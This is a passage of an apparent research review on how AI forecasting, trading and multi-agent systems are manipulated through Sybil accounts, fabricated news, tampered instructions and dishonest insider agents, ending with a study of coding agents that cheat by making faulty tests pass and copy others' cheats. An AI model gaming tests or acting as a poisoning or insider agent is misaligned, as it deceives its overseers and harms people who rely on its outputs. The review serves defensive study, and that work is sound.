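A system can also make new accounts earn influence instead of buying it. Reputation systems often score each account by who has approved of whom. Traupman cites a proof that any such system is open to Sybil attacks if the scores depend only on the pattern of approvals. An attacker with enough accounts can copy the whole network, putting one of those accounts in the position of the most trusted member. Because the pattern is the same, that account gets the same score as the trusted member.

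*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) showed that some systems resist Sybil attacks by treating accounts differently from the start. For example, the system's owner may choose a few trusted members and measure how much trust can flow from them to each account. Suppose honest members have given one of an attacker's accounts five units of trust. The attacker's other accounts can receive trust only through that one, so none of them can score above five.

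However, this limits each account's score but not their combined score. If the system calculates the flow to each account separately and a vote adds up the scores, 100 accounts with five units each count for 500. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri et al., 2021) later proposed stricter requirements for networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks.

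Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, applies reputation to AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. An agent gains reputation when others accept its contributions or when its vote matches the final decision, and it loses reputation in the opposite cases. Every new account starts with the same small voting weight, w, and keeps it until it has a long enough record. An operator who adds m new accounts therefore gains at most

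m × w.

This limit is linear, so each additional account adds a little influence. If a newcomer's vote counts for a hundredth of a trusted agent's, an operator needs 10,000 accounts to match 100 trusted agents. That would be hard if each account needed a person, but it would have been trivial on Moltbook. Johnson acknowledges that creating agents costs almost nothing and that a patient attacker can wait for new accounts to mature. The paper recommends limiting registration rates and charging operators, so reputation depends on these other defences.

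Johnson's system also limits the weight of any single account, to stop one agent from dominating. An operator can get around this by dividing activity among several accounts that each stay below the limit.

The system also depends on starting with an honest majority. Accounts gain reputation by voting with the weighted majority, so if attackers hold that majority, honest agents lose reputation for disagreeing with them. Johnson admits that the argument is circular and claims only that the system can preserve an existing honest majority.

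Johnson tested the design in simulations with 100 agents. In the harsher of two scenarios, only 25 were honest, and the rest were careless, faulty or manipulative. Of the items the system accepted, 80.7% were good, compared with 74.0% under an ordinary majority vote. Removing the reputation weights lowered the figure by 6.9 percentage points, so they account for most of the advantage. The results suggest that reputation helps against a fixed population of bad agents, but the simulations did not test Sybil attacks because attackers could not register new accounts.

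Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking of AI agents that combines several of these defences. A new agent starts with little influence and gains more over time. It gains influence faster if its operator puts up a stake or can prove what software the agent runs. The organisation that compiles the ranking audits a random 1% to 5% of the reported interactions to catch groups of agents that hire one another to appear popular.

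### Giving near-duplicates no extra weight

All these defences are meant to control accounts. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) instead limits what an operator gains by posting the same message many times, whoever owns the accounts.

Their method needs a measure of how different two posts are. For a given threshold, software links every pair of posts whose difference is below it. Posts with the same links form a group. In the simplest version, each group gets an equal share of the total weight, which is split among its members. The software repeats this for every threshold up to a maximum and averages the results, because no single threshold can separate copies from independent posts.

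Suppose a feed contains four unrelated posts, and an attacker adds copies of one of them. The copies differ from the original and from one another by a tenth of the maximum threshold. For the lowest tenth of thresholds, they count as separate posts. For the rest, they form one group with the original and share a quarter of the weight. With 16 copies, the attacker's share is

0.1 × 17/20 + 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.31.

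| Copies added | Attacker's share if all posts count equally | Attacker's share under the method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 16 | 85% | 31% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 32.5% |

Berriaud and colleagues proved that the attacker's share always has a limit that does not depend on the number of copies. The limit is very loose, though, because it grows with the square of the number of other posts. In their example, a feed of 26 posts and 20 added copies, the limit is far above 100%. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore comes from the example's results. The attacker had almost half of the feed when all posts counted equally, but only about as much as a few independent posts under the method.

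The same feed contained six similar posts from independent users, and the method reduced their weight too. Berriaud and colleagues accept this as unavoidable if nothing in the data distinguishes real agreement from coordinated copying. This is a serious drawback for forecasting agents, because ten agents that examine different evidence and all arrive at 70% would look like one agent with ten accounts, and the aggregator would discard valuable independent confirmation.

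The result also depends on how the software measures difference. Measures based on wording are easy to fool, as Bara's test of a similarity filter showed. Berriaud and colleagues suggest that a platform could instead compare how accounts behave, such as which links they share, but have not tested the method on real data.

An attacker who knows the maximum threshold can also write messages that differ by more than the threshold. Berriaud and colleagues reply that such messages may no longer support the same claim, so a platform can set the maximum at the point where messages stop reinforcing one another. This is reasonable for variations on a single rumour, but less so for an agent that trades on news. False reports that a company's chief executive has been arrested and that its largest factory has burned down would have little text in common, but both would give the agent a reason to sell.

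## Experiments with fabricated news

If one false article can mislead the agents, an operator may not need many accounts. In 2026, several research groups measured how much false news changes the forecasts and trades that agents make. They added the false material to private copies of news archives, search results and price histories, so nobody published a false story or placed a real order.

### One false article in an archive of 17.4 million

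*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used 500 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench whose outcomes were already known. One asked whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025. The news archive held 17.4 million articles from about 10,600 publishers. For each question, a forecasting system could search only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date, so it could not find later news that revealed the answer.

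The systems ran on two small open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each system wrote search queries, retrieved 20 articles, rated their relevance, summarized the highest-rated ones and took the median of five forecasts. A language model playing the attacker wrote false articles about each question without seeing the system or its queries.

A forecast counted as flipped if it crossed 50% in the attacker's direction. On a system with ordinary forecasting instructions, one article arguing for "yes" flipped 56% of eligible forecasts, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. Lu and Zhang also ran a version in which the articles always argued against the system's original forecast. Five of these articles flipped 69% of forecasts on the same system and 73% on a second system, which had instructions to give weight to base rates and to be sceptical of single-source reports.

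False claims did not cause all of these flips. Language models vary from run to run, and simply repeating the forecasts flipped 12% of them. Extra coverage can also move a forecast by making an event seem more likely than it is. To measure this, Lu and Zhang added five neutral articles per question, which covered the same topic but gave both sides equal weight. These flipped 30% of forecasts from "no" to "yes", compared with 74% for five articles that argued for "yes". The difference of 44 percentage points is the effect of what the articles argued, rather than of the added coverage. Lu and Zhang did not test a single neutral article, so the 56% figure has no exact baseline.

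At least one of the neutral articles was not neutral, because the published example about Tether reports invented subpoenas, which is bad news for the company. If many of the others were like it, the control overstates the effect of extra neutral coverage, and the true effect of one-sided articles is larger than 44 points.

The false article in the same example says that Tether has already filed for bankruptcy. After reading five such articles, the system raised its estimated probability of Tether's insolvency from 15% to 95%. Anyone who believed the articles would have been right to do the same, so the system's mistake was trusting them.

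The named publisher made no difference. The same articles moved forecasts by about 21 percentage points whether they were attributed to a major news agency, an obscure website or one of the archive's most frequent outlets. This may be partly because the model made its forecast from bullet-point summaries that may have left the publisher out.

A system that kept at most five highly relevant articles forecast better on real news than one that kept up to ten, but it was easier to mislead with false articles. The attacker had written the false articles for the question, so they scored an average of 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, compared with 3.4 for real ones. Stricter selection therefore removed real articles faster than false ones.

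The systems forecast poorly even before the attack. Only 15% of the questions ended in "yes", so answering 15% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.127. The system with the stricter selection scored 0.184 on honest news and 0.372 when five articles argued against its forecasts. Lu and Zhang also describe runs in which genuine coverage misled the system badly, so it may have overreacted to any evidence on the topic.

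### Newer models and larger forecasting systems

*One Fabrication Is Enough* tested five stronger models on 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy. In some runs, the researchers put a false article at the top of the five passages the model read. In others, they added it to the archive and left the system to find it. The table shows how often a model that first forecast the opposite outcome switched to the one the article supported after reading it.

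| Model | Share-price questions | Prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | Not tested |

The combined rate was 82% for share prices across the first three models and 74% for prediction markets across all four. When the models repeated share-price forecasts without the article, they reversed 17% of them. The instructions had warned the models that the evidence might be unreliable.

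A small change can reverse a share-price forecast, for example from a gain of 0.3% to a loss of 0.7%, and the median change was only one percentage point. But weak original forecasts do not explain the result, because one article still reversed the forecast on 76% of the 83 questions where the original forecast opposed the article and was large enough to act on.

As a control, the researchers put a genuine recent article in the same position. It changed 22% of decisions about shares, compared with 64% for the false one. On prediction-market questions, the figures were 17% and 52%. The genuine article had about a third of the effect, and the researchers conclude that most of the movement came from the invented claim. This does not show that false news persuades models more than true news, because each false article supported a particular answer, while the genuine one was just news that the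 system had not retrieved. A genuine report of an equally dramatic event might have moved the forecast just as far, and that change would have been appropriate.

A reversal is not always an error either. Suppose a forecaster puts an event at 30%. It would say 90% if a new article were genuine and stay at 30% if the article were invented. If p is the probability that the article is genuine, the forecast should be

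0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × p = 0.3 + 0.6p,

which passes 50% once p is above one third. A reader who thinks the article is probably false can therefore be right to change sides.

The models' explanations are better evidence that they trusted the articles too much. In the simplest system that the researchers audited, 95% of the explanations gave the false event as the reason for the forecast, and only 6% expressed any doubt that it had happened. In separate calls, the researchers asked four models whether individual passages were fabricated. The models classified 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine passages. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, they picked the right one 94% of the time. They could apparently identify the most suspicious passage, but they hardly used this ability when forecasting.

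*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports a similar gap for agents that search the web and write long reports. Several models had already classified the planted material as misleading, yet agents still adopted its false conclusions, even after limited exposure.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents search separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts. xAI's Grok system averages eight forecasts. On share-price questions, a simple system with one search found the false article in 17% of runs. The AIA Forecaster found it in 88% and the Grok system in 90%, because many agents with their own queries find articles, true or false, that a single query misses.

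Finding the article did not always change the final forecast, as the reversal rates for systems doing their own searches show.

| System | Share prices | Sports | Politics | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 33% | 16% | 31% | 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 33% | 22% | 63% | 46% |
| Grok system | 41% | 26% | 74% | 57% |

On share prices, the AIA Forecaster did no worse than the single search. The single search rarely found the fabricated article, so most of its reversals were random variation. The AIA Forecaster usually found the article but read it among about 22 passages instead of five, which weakened the article's influence. On politics and the economy, the large systems did clearly worse than the single search.

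The choice of model mattered more than the choice of system. When the researchers placed the article in the AIA Forecaster's search results, the system reversed 54% of the share-price forecasts that opposed the article when running on the first three models in the earlier table, and 96% when running on Grok 4.20.

### How average accuracy hid the harm

The forecasts on the 183 share-price questions did not get worse under attack. The table shows how often they got the direction of the price right.

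| Questions | Without the false article | With the false article |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| 87 on which the article pointed the wrong way | 50% | 15% |
| 96 on which the article pointed the right way | 46% | 86% |

The attacker chose a direction before anyone knew the outcome, and 96 of the 183 choices turned out right. A system that copied the attacker every time would have been right 52% of the time, the same average as the attacked system. The apparent gain of four points is within the range of chance. Someone monitoring only the average would not have noticed the attack, even though the attacker now largely determined when the forecasts were right and which way a customer trading on them would bet.

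Accuracy hides manipulation in this way only when the attacker is right about as often as the system would have been. In Lu and Zhang's experiments, 85% of the questions ended in "no", so five articles arguing for "yes" worsened the Brier score of the system with the stricter selection from 0.184 to 0.432. Its owner would have noticed that change. Five articles arguing for "no" flipped 65% of eligible forecasts, but the score improved slightly, to 0.177. An attacker who pushes towards the usual outcome can control many forecasts while the system appears to get better.

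For this reason, *One Fabrication Is Enough* recommends monitoring which passages decide a forecast. An owner could rerun a forecast without its most influential article and see how much it changes. A large change would show that the forecast depends on a single source, but it would not prove that the article is false.

### Two false articles that disagree

An attacker may want to make a forecast useless rather than push it in a particular direction. The researchers expected two false articles with opposite implications to make the models cautious. They tested this on 41 share-price questions, after setting the smallest price move on which a trader would act. Without false news, 68% of the forecast moves were smaller than that. The share fell to 30% with one false article and was 31% with two opposing ones.

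The models therefore stayed as confident as they had been with one article, but the direction of their forecasts became much harder to predict. It matched the attacker's first article in 44% of forecasts, down from 86% when that article appeared alone. For the chip maker Texas Instruments, for example, the original forecast was a rise of 0.6% over five days. The model predicted a rise of 4.0% when the good news came first and a fall of 6.5% when it came second. Order usually had a smaller effect, and changed the direction in about 9% of cases.

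In their explanations, the models mentioned the conflict 83% of the time, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction. The format may have contributed, because the instructions required a number and did not allow a refusal. A single number also cannot express the view that the price will move sharply in an unknown direction. But a model unsure of the direction could have given a forecast close to zero, and the models rarely did.

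### False evidence and trading decisions

Trading agents turn what they read into orders. In about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 US stocks, Wang and Saxena compared false evidence with prompt injection. Their main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and received real price data, ordinary news and one added text. False evidence changed 62% of its decisions and prompt injection changed 14%. (The second figure rises to 16% without a group of texts about tools that this agent did not have.)

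The gap makes sense because the agent's job is to act on news, not to follow instructions in it. Good results on prompt injection tests therefore give little assurance that an agent will resist false news.

To rule out random variation, Wang and Saxena repeated the honest runs 150 times, and no decision changed. They had no equivalent of the neutral articles, so the 62% includes any effect of simply adding a text. That effect is probably small, because most of the changes went in a particular direction. In a second set of tests, with texts that imitated real business events, the agent traded in the direction the text supported in 87% of the changed decisions.

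The agent also responded to superficial signs of credibility in the wording, and the same claim could lose all its effect without them. This appears to conflict with Lu and Zhang's finding that the publisher's name made no difference. Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading agent weighs signs of a source that a forecaster ignores. The results may also differ because Lu and Zhang changed the label attached to an article, while the trading experiment changed the text itself, which the model was certain to read.

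The success rate ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, partly because the agent had different plans for different stocks. False evidence changed 68% of its decisions on stocks it had planned to leave alone and 48% on stocks it had planned to buy. An average over 15 stocks on particular days may therefore not apply to another portfolio.

Subtler misinformation had less effect. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to real news for an agent trading Bitcoin. False items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, but only 26.67% of its decisions changed, even though the attacker could also alter the agent's instructions, which someone who only posts false news cannot do. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, genuine articles with one altered fact reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, while wholly invented articles reversed 74% in the same system.

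### From a changed decision to a changed portfolio

Wang and Saxena also simulated two months of trading in six stocks. Each agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A false report of good news led it to buy about $16,000 of shares, or roughly 80% of what it could spend.

If 1,000 agents made unrelated mistakes, many of their orders would cancel out because some would buy while others sold. A false report in a feed that they all read pushes them in the same direction, so their orders add up:

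1,000 × $16,000 = $16 million.

Reaching the extra agents costs the attacker nothing. The calculation assumes that every agent has an account of this size and reacts to the report, but the researchers did not simulate that many agents. Their agents traded at historical prices, so the orders did not affect prices.

Large orders do not necessarily lead to large losses. When false good news continued throughout the two months, the agents finished with $1,309 more on average than without it, mostly because one stock did very well. Continual false bad news left them $309 worse off on average. As with accuracy, the result depended on whether the attacker happened to push in the right direction. An owner who looked only at profit could have concluded that the false good news was helping.

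*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) also found smaller effects on portfolios than the rates of changed decisions might suggest. Its agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large technology and other Nasdaq stocks over one month. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81% without the extra news feed, 11.59% with genuine news from it, and 5.26% with fabricated news. Compared with genuine news, the fabricated news reduced its return by 6.33 percentage points, or about $317, but the account still made a profit.

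A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with fabricated news. Yan and colleagues say the fixed sequence partly protected it, but they cannot establish this because they report no run of the same agent with genuine news. In their other experiments, it earned only about 1% when nobody attacked it, less than it earned with fabricated news. One month of trading is also too short to separate the effect of false news from luck.

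### Do larger models resist better?

Wang and Saxena replayed five of their most effective texts on two larger models, using five stocks. The texts changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. Each figure covers only 25 combinations of text and stock, so small differences mean little.

The two larger models had similar averages, but GPT-5, the more capable one, was better than GPT-4o at resisting invented events and worse at resisting false market indicators. Texts that invented a specific event changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions and 43% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 never acted on those texts for the two stocks it had planned to leave alone. A false set of market indicators changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions and none of GPT-4o's, although both models had access to the real figures.

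Most of these tests marked the added text as adversarial. Real attackers do not label their work, so these tests may understate the danger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every marked text, but the same texts changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines. For the three other models in that comparison, the texts presented as headlines changed 60% to 72% of decisions.

Larger models did better on a different task, recommending products and services. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, put false pages into the search results of 13 models. The table shows how often models from four families recommended what the attacker wanted.

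| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Haiku 4.5: 12.5% | Sonnet 4.6: 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Nano: 6.4% | Mini: 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Flash: 20.1% | Pro: 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 3 Flash: 31.4% | 3.1 Pro: 21.2% |

Attacks succeeded more often when more distinct sources supported the false claim, but repeating one source made no difference. The models therefore discounted exact repetition, but not agreement among several sources, even when one attacker had invented them all.

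Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score had a downside. In an additional test with no attack present, it rejected a legitimate software product in eight of ten cases. Its results of 0% on recommendations and 46% on trading news show that a model's resistance on one task is a poor guide to its resistance on another. A shopper's agent can recommend a different product, while a trading agent that has just read about a fraud must decide whether to believe the report.

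The tests behind the 56% for Lu and Zhang's small models and the 74% to 82% in *One Fabrication Is Enough* differed too much to show that newer models are easier to fool. The small models' system had to find the fabricated article among millions and could keep up to ten articles, while the newer models always received it at the top of five passages.

None of these experiments included the strongest models available in December 2026. Newer models may be better at noticing that nobody else has reported a major event, or at searching for confirmation before they act, but they still cannot tell from a well-written article alone whether the event happened.

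### Small archives and missing denials

The archives in *One Fabrication Is Enough* contained only about 2,900 to 4,500 passages each, so the retrieval rate of about 90% may not hold on the open web. But a large archive alone is not much protection. In Lu and Zhang's archive of 17.4 million articles, the system retrieved 84% of the false articles written for its questions. Neither study tested whether a commercial search engine would find and rank a new page.

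The choice of attack texts probably raised some of the success rates. For the share-price questions, the researchers used only false articles that had already moved a separate model in the intended direction. Such articles are suitable for studying what a capable attacker could do, but they do not show how often an ordinary false rumour would succeed. On the other hand, the attackers in Lu and Zhang, Wang and Saxena, and *One Fabrication Is Enough* could not adjust their texts after seeing how the target responded, as a persistent attacker might. The attacker in the Bitcoin tests by Liu and colleagues did learn from the agent's earlier decisions.

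The most important omission from these experiments is news that contradicts the false report. Wang and Saxena surrounded a false report with up to 240 other headlines, and it still changed every decision in that test. But those headlines covered general market news, and none disputed the claim. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, only the attacker's articles in the archive mentioned the invented events, and no company or official issued a denial.

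Those conditions resemble the first minutes after a false report, when an agent that trades immediately is most at risk. They are less realistic for a forecaster that can wait. Denials of the false White House report in 2013 and the tariff rumour in 2025 came within about 20 minutes, so an agent that checked again after an hour would have had evidence that was missing from these experiments.

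## Experiments on how agents are connected

Companies that build trading or research systems often divide the work among several agents, partly in the hope that they will catch each other's mistakes. But an agent can also repeat a false claim, and the agents that read its report may mistake the repetition for confirmation. Which effect is stronger may depend on the topology, the pattern of who reads whose output.

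In a single-agent setup, one agent reads everything and decides. In a chain, each agent works from the previous agent's report. For example, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to a trader. In a star, several analysts report separately to a central agent, which decides or passes a summary to a trader. In a debate, the analysts read one another's views and revise their own before anyone decides.

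### One false claim in four layouts

Wang and Saxena tested the same five false texts in all four layouts, using eight stocks and running each combination five times. They kept the market data, the ordinary news and the trader's instructions the same. The table shows how often a false text changed the final decision to buy, sell or hold.

| Layout | Compared with the single agent's decision on honest news | Compared with the layout's own decision on honest news |
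|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Star | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

A layout that rarely traded would seem to resist false news, so Wang and Saxena also compared each layout's decisions with those it made on honest news. The star's rate hardly changed. On honest news, it traded one of the eight stocks, as did the single agent. So few trades can rule out a large difference in caution between the two, but not a small one. The honest news was also ordinary, so the comparison cannot show whether the star would have ignored a true report of a chief executive's arrest.

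In every run with several agents, at least one intermediate agent repeated the false story. The trader in the star setup received a hedged summary of the story and usually chose not to act. The trader in the debate setup read the full record of a two-round exchange in which the analysts appeared to agree on the story.

One possible explanation is that groups resist a false signal when their members have separate information and the decider can decline to act, and amplify it when their members keep hearing the same claim. The star supports only part of this, because its three analysts looked at the same feed from different angles, so separate information cannot explain its 9%. The hedging may explain more. When Wang and Saxena reworded claims as unconfirmed for the single agent, the success rate fell by 60% to 80%. The star may therefore have helped mainly by rewriting the claim.

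The experiment cannot settle this, because the star and the debate differ in two ways. In the debate, the analysts read one another's views, and the trader got a transcript instead of a summary. Wang and Saxena did not test a star whose trader read the analysts' raw reports, which would separate the two effects.

### Analysts with separate sources

In *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026), one analyst agent read only social media posts, another only news and a third only company fundamentals. Only the social media feed contained false posts, all strongly negative about Apple. The analysts reported to one or more coordinators, which formed the trading view. For comparison, a single agent read all three sources.

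The systems traded Apple shares at historical prices from November 2021. The table shows how many percentage points the false posts added to or took from the month's return, averaged over five runs.

| Layout | 15% of posts read were false | 45% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
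| One coordinator for good news, one for bad | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators, each comparing two sources | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

The groups seem to have done better because some agents reached a view before they saw the false claim. With 45% false posts and one coordinator, the coordinator's forecast shifted less than half as far as the social media analyst's, because the two other analysts had formed their views without seeing the posts. The single agent had the same honest news and fundamentals but read them alongside the false posts, and having that separate information was not enough to protect it.

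This is a better test of structure than comparing Wang and Saxena's star and debate setups, because every version had the same sources and tools. But the versions still differed in more than structure. Extra coordinators meant extra model calls, and the coordinators in the last two versions also had special instructions, such as giving less weight to outliers.

Sua and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. The versions with several coordinators again lost much less than the single agent. But the group with one coordinator lost slightly more than the single agent when 60% of the posts were false (5.4 points against 5.2) and clearly more at 75% (6.1 against 4.7). A single coordinator therefore does not reliably protect the group once most of one analyst's evidence is false.

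All these returns come from one stock in one month, and they depend on which way prices happened to move, as do the profits and losses in Wang and Saxena's simulated portfolios. The shifts in the forecasts are better evidence of manipulation, and they were also largest for the single agent.

### Four layouts with no consistent winner

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found no layout that always resists manipulation. It too used three analysts, who read market data, social media and news respectively. It tested a chain, a star, a majority vote among the analysts, and a design in which the analysts revised their reports after reading one another's and a central agent then decided.

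The systems made daily decisions about Bitcoin and four large technology stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. In one attack, false articles replaced a tenth of the news. The table shows how often this changed the decision to the one the attacker wanted, counting only days when the honest decision was different.

| Layout | GPT-4.1, push to sell | GPT-4.1, push to buy | Qwen3, push to sell | Qwen3, push to buy |
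|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1% | 44% | 4% | 43% |
| Peer revision, then a decider | 2% | 14% | 29% | 85% |
| Chain | 5% | 42% | 23% | 78% |
| Star | 6% | 24% | 17% | 67% |

Voting did best in three of the four tests and worst in the fourth, where GPT-4.1 was pushed to buy. On 45% of the days when it could be pushed to buy, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so the misled news analyst needed only to supply the second of three votes. When GPT-4.1 was pushed to sell, honest analysts rarely provided that extra vote. Corrupting two of the three sources raised the success rate for buying from 44% to 69%.

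Peer revision gave GPT-4.1 its best result against false good news, but it gave Qwen3 its worst results against both false good news and false bad news. Na and colleagues think that Qwen3's analysts spread the false report when they revised, though they did not isolate this effect.

They also tried to explain the results by dilution, the idea that each extra step weakens a false report. Their score for how much of a report survives is

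1 / (1 + k),

where k is the number of extra steps that combine reports before the decision. The star scores 1, the chain 1/2 and peer revision 1/3, while a vote scores zero by assumption. The score matched the layouts' average success rates well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88 for the two models. But Na and colleagues devised it after seeing the results, and four layouts are very few. Across individual runs, the correlation was only 0.18.

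Some of the success rates also include changes that the attack did not cause. In another test, an attacker tampered with the market analyst's instructions to make Qwen3 buy. By the usual count, this succeeded on 40% of eligible days with peer revision and 52% with the chain, yet both systems bought less often overall than without the attack. Qwen3 already chose to buy on most days, so its success rates for attacks toward buying are based on as few as 45 days.

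These details explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Wang and Saxena put false text in a feed that all the analysts shared, while Na and colleagues corrupted one of three sources. Wang and Saxena counted any changed action as a success, while Na and colleagues counted only changes to the attacker's chosen action. In one study's star, an aggregator wrote a summary for a separate trader, and in the other's, the central agent read the reports and decided. We therefore can't conclude much about stars in general from rates of 9% for one and 67% for the other.

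The studies generally show that one agent working alone is a weak design, with Wang and Saxena's debate the clear exception. Across three attacks that pushed for buying, Na and colleagues' single agent gave in 70% of the time with GPT-4.1, compared with 29% to 48% for the groups. With Qwen3, the single agent gave in 88% of the time and the groups 60% to 82%.

### Does discussion itself help?

Measuring the effect of discussion requires comparing agents that talk with agents that have read the same material but don't talk. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with groups of three agents. Zero to three of the agents read a false passage before answering commonsense, factual or moral questions. In one version, the agents debated for several turns and then voted. In the other, the same model gave three separate answers,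 which went to a vote without debate.

When one of the three agents had read the passage, debate was never significantly more accurate than the silent vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. The debating groups had seemed robust only because the two other agents could outvote the misinformed one, which they could do just as well without debating.

When two or three agents had read the misleading passage, debate often raised accuracy, by up to 24 points. One of the three models, Llama 3.3, benefited only on some tasks. Even so, a debate in which every agent had read the passage was 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not.

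That seems to contradict Wang and Saxena, whose debate failed when all its analysts had the false text. The difference in tasks may explain the conflicting results. An agent that has read a false answer to a factual question may still know the true one from training and bring it up in discussion, but it can't know from training whether a chief executive was arrested this morning.

The misinformed agent had influence because it disagreed with the others more often, and sometimes because it spoke last. In debates where the last speaker's answer counted as the group's, speaking order could decide the outcome. The results also count against repetition as the cause of the harm. An agent that disagreed with the misinformed one was no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's, and the groups did not drift towards the false answer over several turns.

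Becker and colleagues also tried adding a fourth agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. This never improved accuracy, perhaps because the other agents had already stated their answers. But a one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points in votes where all three agents had read the false passage, with no significant loss when the passage was true.

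*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) describes a similarly strict design for five layouts, including a chain and a two-round debate. Only the messages that each agent sees change, while the agents, the randomness of their answers and the final vote stay the same. None of the trading studies controlled its comparison this tightly. None tested the same group with and without a decider that could decline to act, so that part of the explanation remains plausible but unproven.

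### Dishonest members

The agents in these experiments mostly reported honestly what they had read. An attacker who controls an agent inside the group can do more, especially if that agent combines the others' reports into a final decision. Such an agent may filter out bad reports, but no other agent checks its decision. Na and colleagues also tested a longer pipeline that ended with a risk manager. False instructions to the risk manager produced the attacker's choice on 96% of eligible days when the aim was to sell and 99% when it was to buy. Tampering with the trader, the agent just before the risk manager, succeeded on only 18% and 14% of days, perhaps because the risk manager could still overrule the trader.

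An insider with no special position can still obstruct a group. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three honest agents in a group of four could agree on a number from 0 to 20 within ten rounds. When the fourth member was also honest, they succeeded in 95% of runs. An insider instructed to prevent agreement lowered this to 86%, and one trained by trial and error lowered it to 83%. With 500 runs for each, the difference between the two insiders could be due to chance.

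The effect also varied with the agents' assigned personalities. A group of two stubborn agents and one neutral one agreed more often with the trained insider (96%) than without it (82%). The insiders only delayed or blocked agreement on an arbitrary number, which is different from making a group believe something false. One dishonest agent in four is within the classical limit for guaranteed agreement, so a suitable protocol could have prevented the failures, but these agents could only talk to each other.

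Dishonest agents can support one another's claims. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let attackers see their allies' arguments and either endorse them or add new ones. Across three models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, groups answered 36% of questions correctly on average when the attackers worked separately and 30% when they cooperated. Most of the difference came from GPT-5 Nano, and cooperation made almost no difference with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

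Their defence, STAR, checks messages sentence by sentence. A language model marks each sentence as true or false, gives a confidence score and writes a correction for each error. If the scores for an agent's sentences marked false add up to a high enough total, the other agents see its message with the corrections, and its vote no longer counts. This keeps any true statements in the message, which would be lost if the system blocked the agent.

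With STAR, the groups answered 70% of questions correctly against both kinds of attack. G-Safeguard, another method, which looks for suspicious agents and isolates them, reached 59% against cooperating attackers, but it beat STAR by 52% to 41% on logic questions with GPT-5 Nano. STAR also depends on a checker that can recognize a false sentence, which is realistic for exam questions but not for breaking news.

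### Copied conduct

Agents can also copy what others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules prohibited writing code just to satisfy the test. An agent could act honestly, by submitting a correct solution that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

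In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

That gap alone does not prove copying, because Vaid controlled only where the first cheater was. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that controlled what each agent saw. When a team's shared record contained one cheat marked as accepted, the share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents that cheated rose from 17% to 58%. Three such cheats raised it only to 68%, so here too repetition mattered less than first exposure.

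An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 attempts to cheat, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it also cheated. A decision-maker that declines to act may protect its own decision but still leave the bad example where other agents can read it.

Agents' tendency to copy cheats varied greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The networks all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of their 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Because every correct solution failed, a cheat also showed other agents how to pass, so some may have copied the method without taking the cheat as permission. Believing a false headline is a different kind of error, so these rates do not apply to it.

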